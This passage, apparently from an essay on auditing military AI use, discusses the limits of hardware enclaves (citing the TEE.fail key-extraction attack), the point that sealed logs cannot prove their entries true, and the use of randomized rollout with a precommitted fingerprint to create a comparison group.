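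The outsider has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever has physical control of the machine. In 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from such chips with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attacker needs access to the hardware, which a deployer has if it keeps the machine in its own building. A neutral data centre would be safer, but an army may refuse to send classified logs there.

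### True facts and fair comparisons

None of these methods can prove that the log entries were true when they were made. If an officer writes "no civilians present" because nobody looked, the fingerprint will protect that mistake just as it would protect a true entry. A zero-knowledge proof will then count the strike as harmless, which is correct according to the log. Only outside evidence, such as a witness, a video or a list of the dead, can expose the error, so the inspector's comparison in the third step is more important than the mathematics around it.

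Sealing records also doesn't create a comparison group. OpenAI's logs already contain one for its claim because they cover both the old model and the new one, although other safeguards changed at about the same time. An army that uses AI in nearly every strike has no such group in its log unless it gives some crews a new version of the software before others. If it chose the order at random and published a cryptographic fingerprint of the list before the first strike, an inspector could later confirm that nobody had moved a crew between groups after seeing the results.
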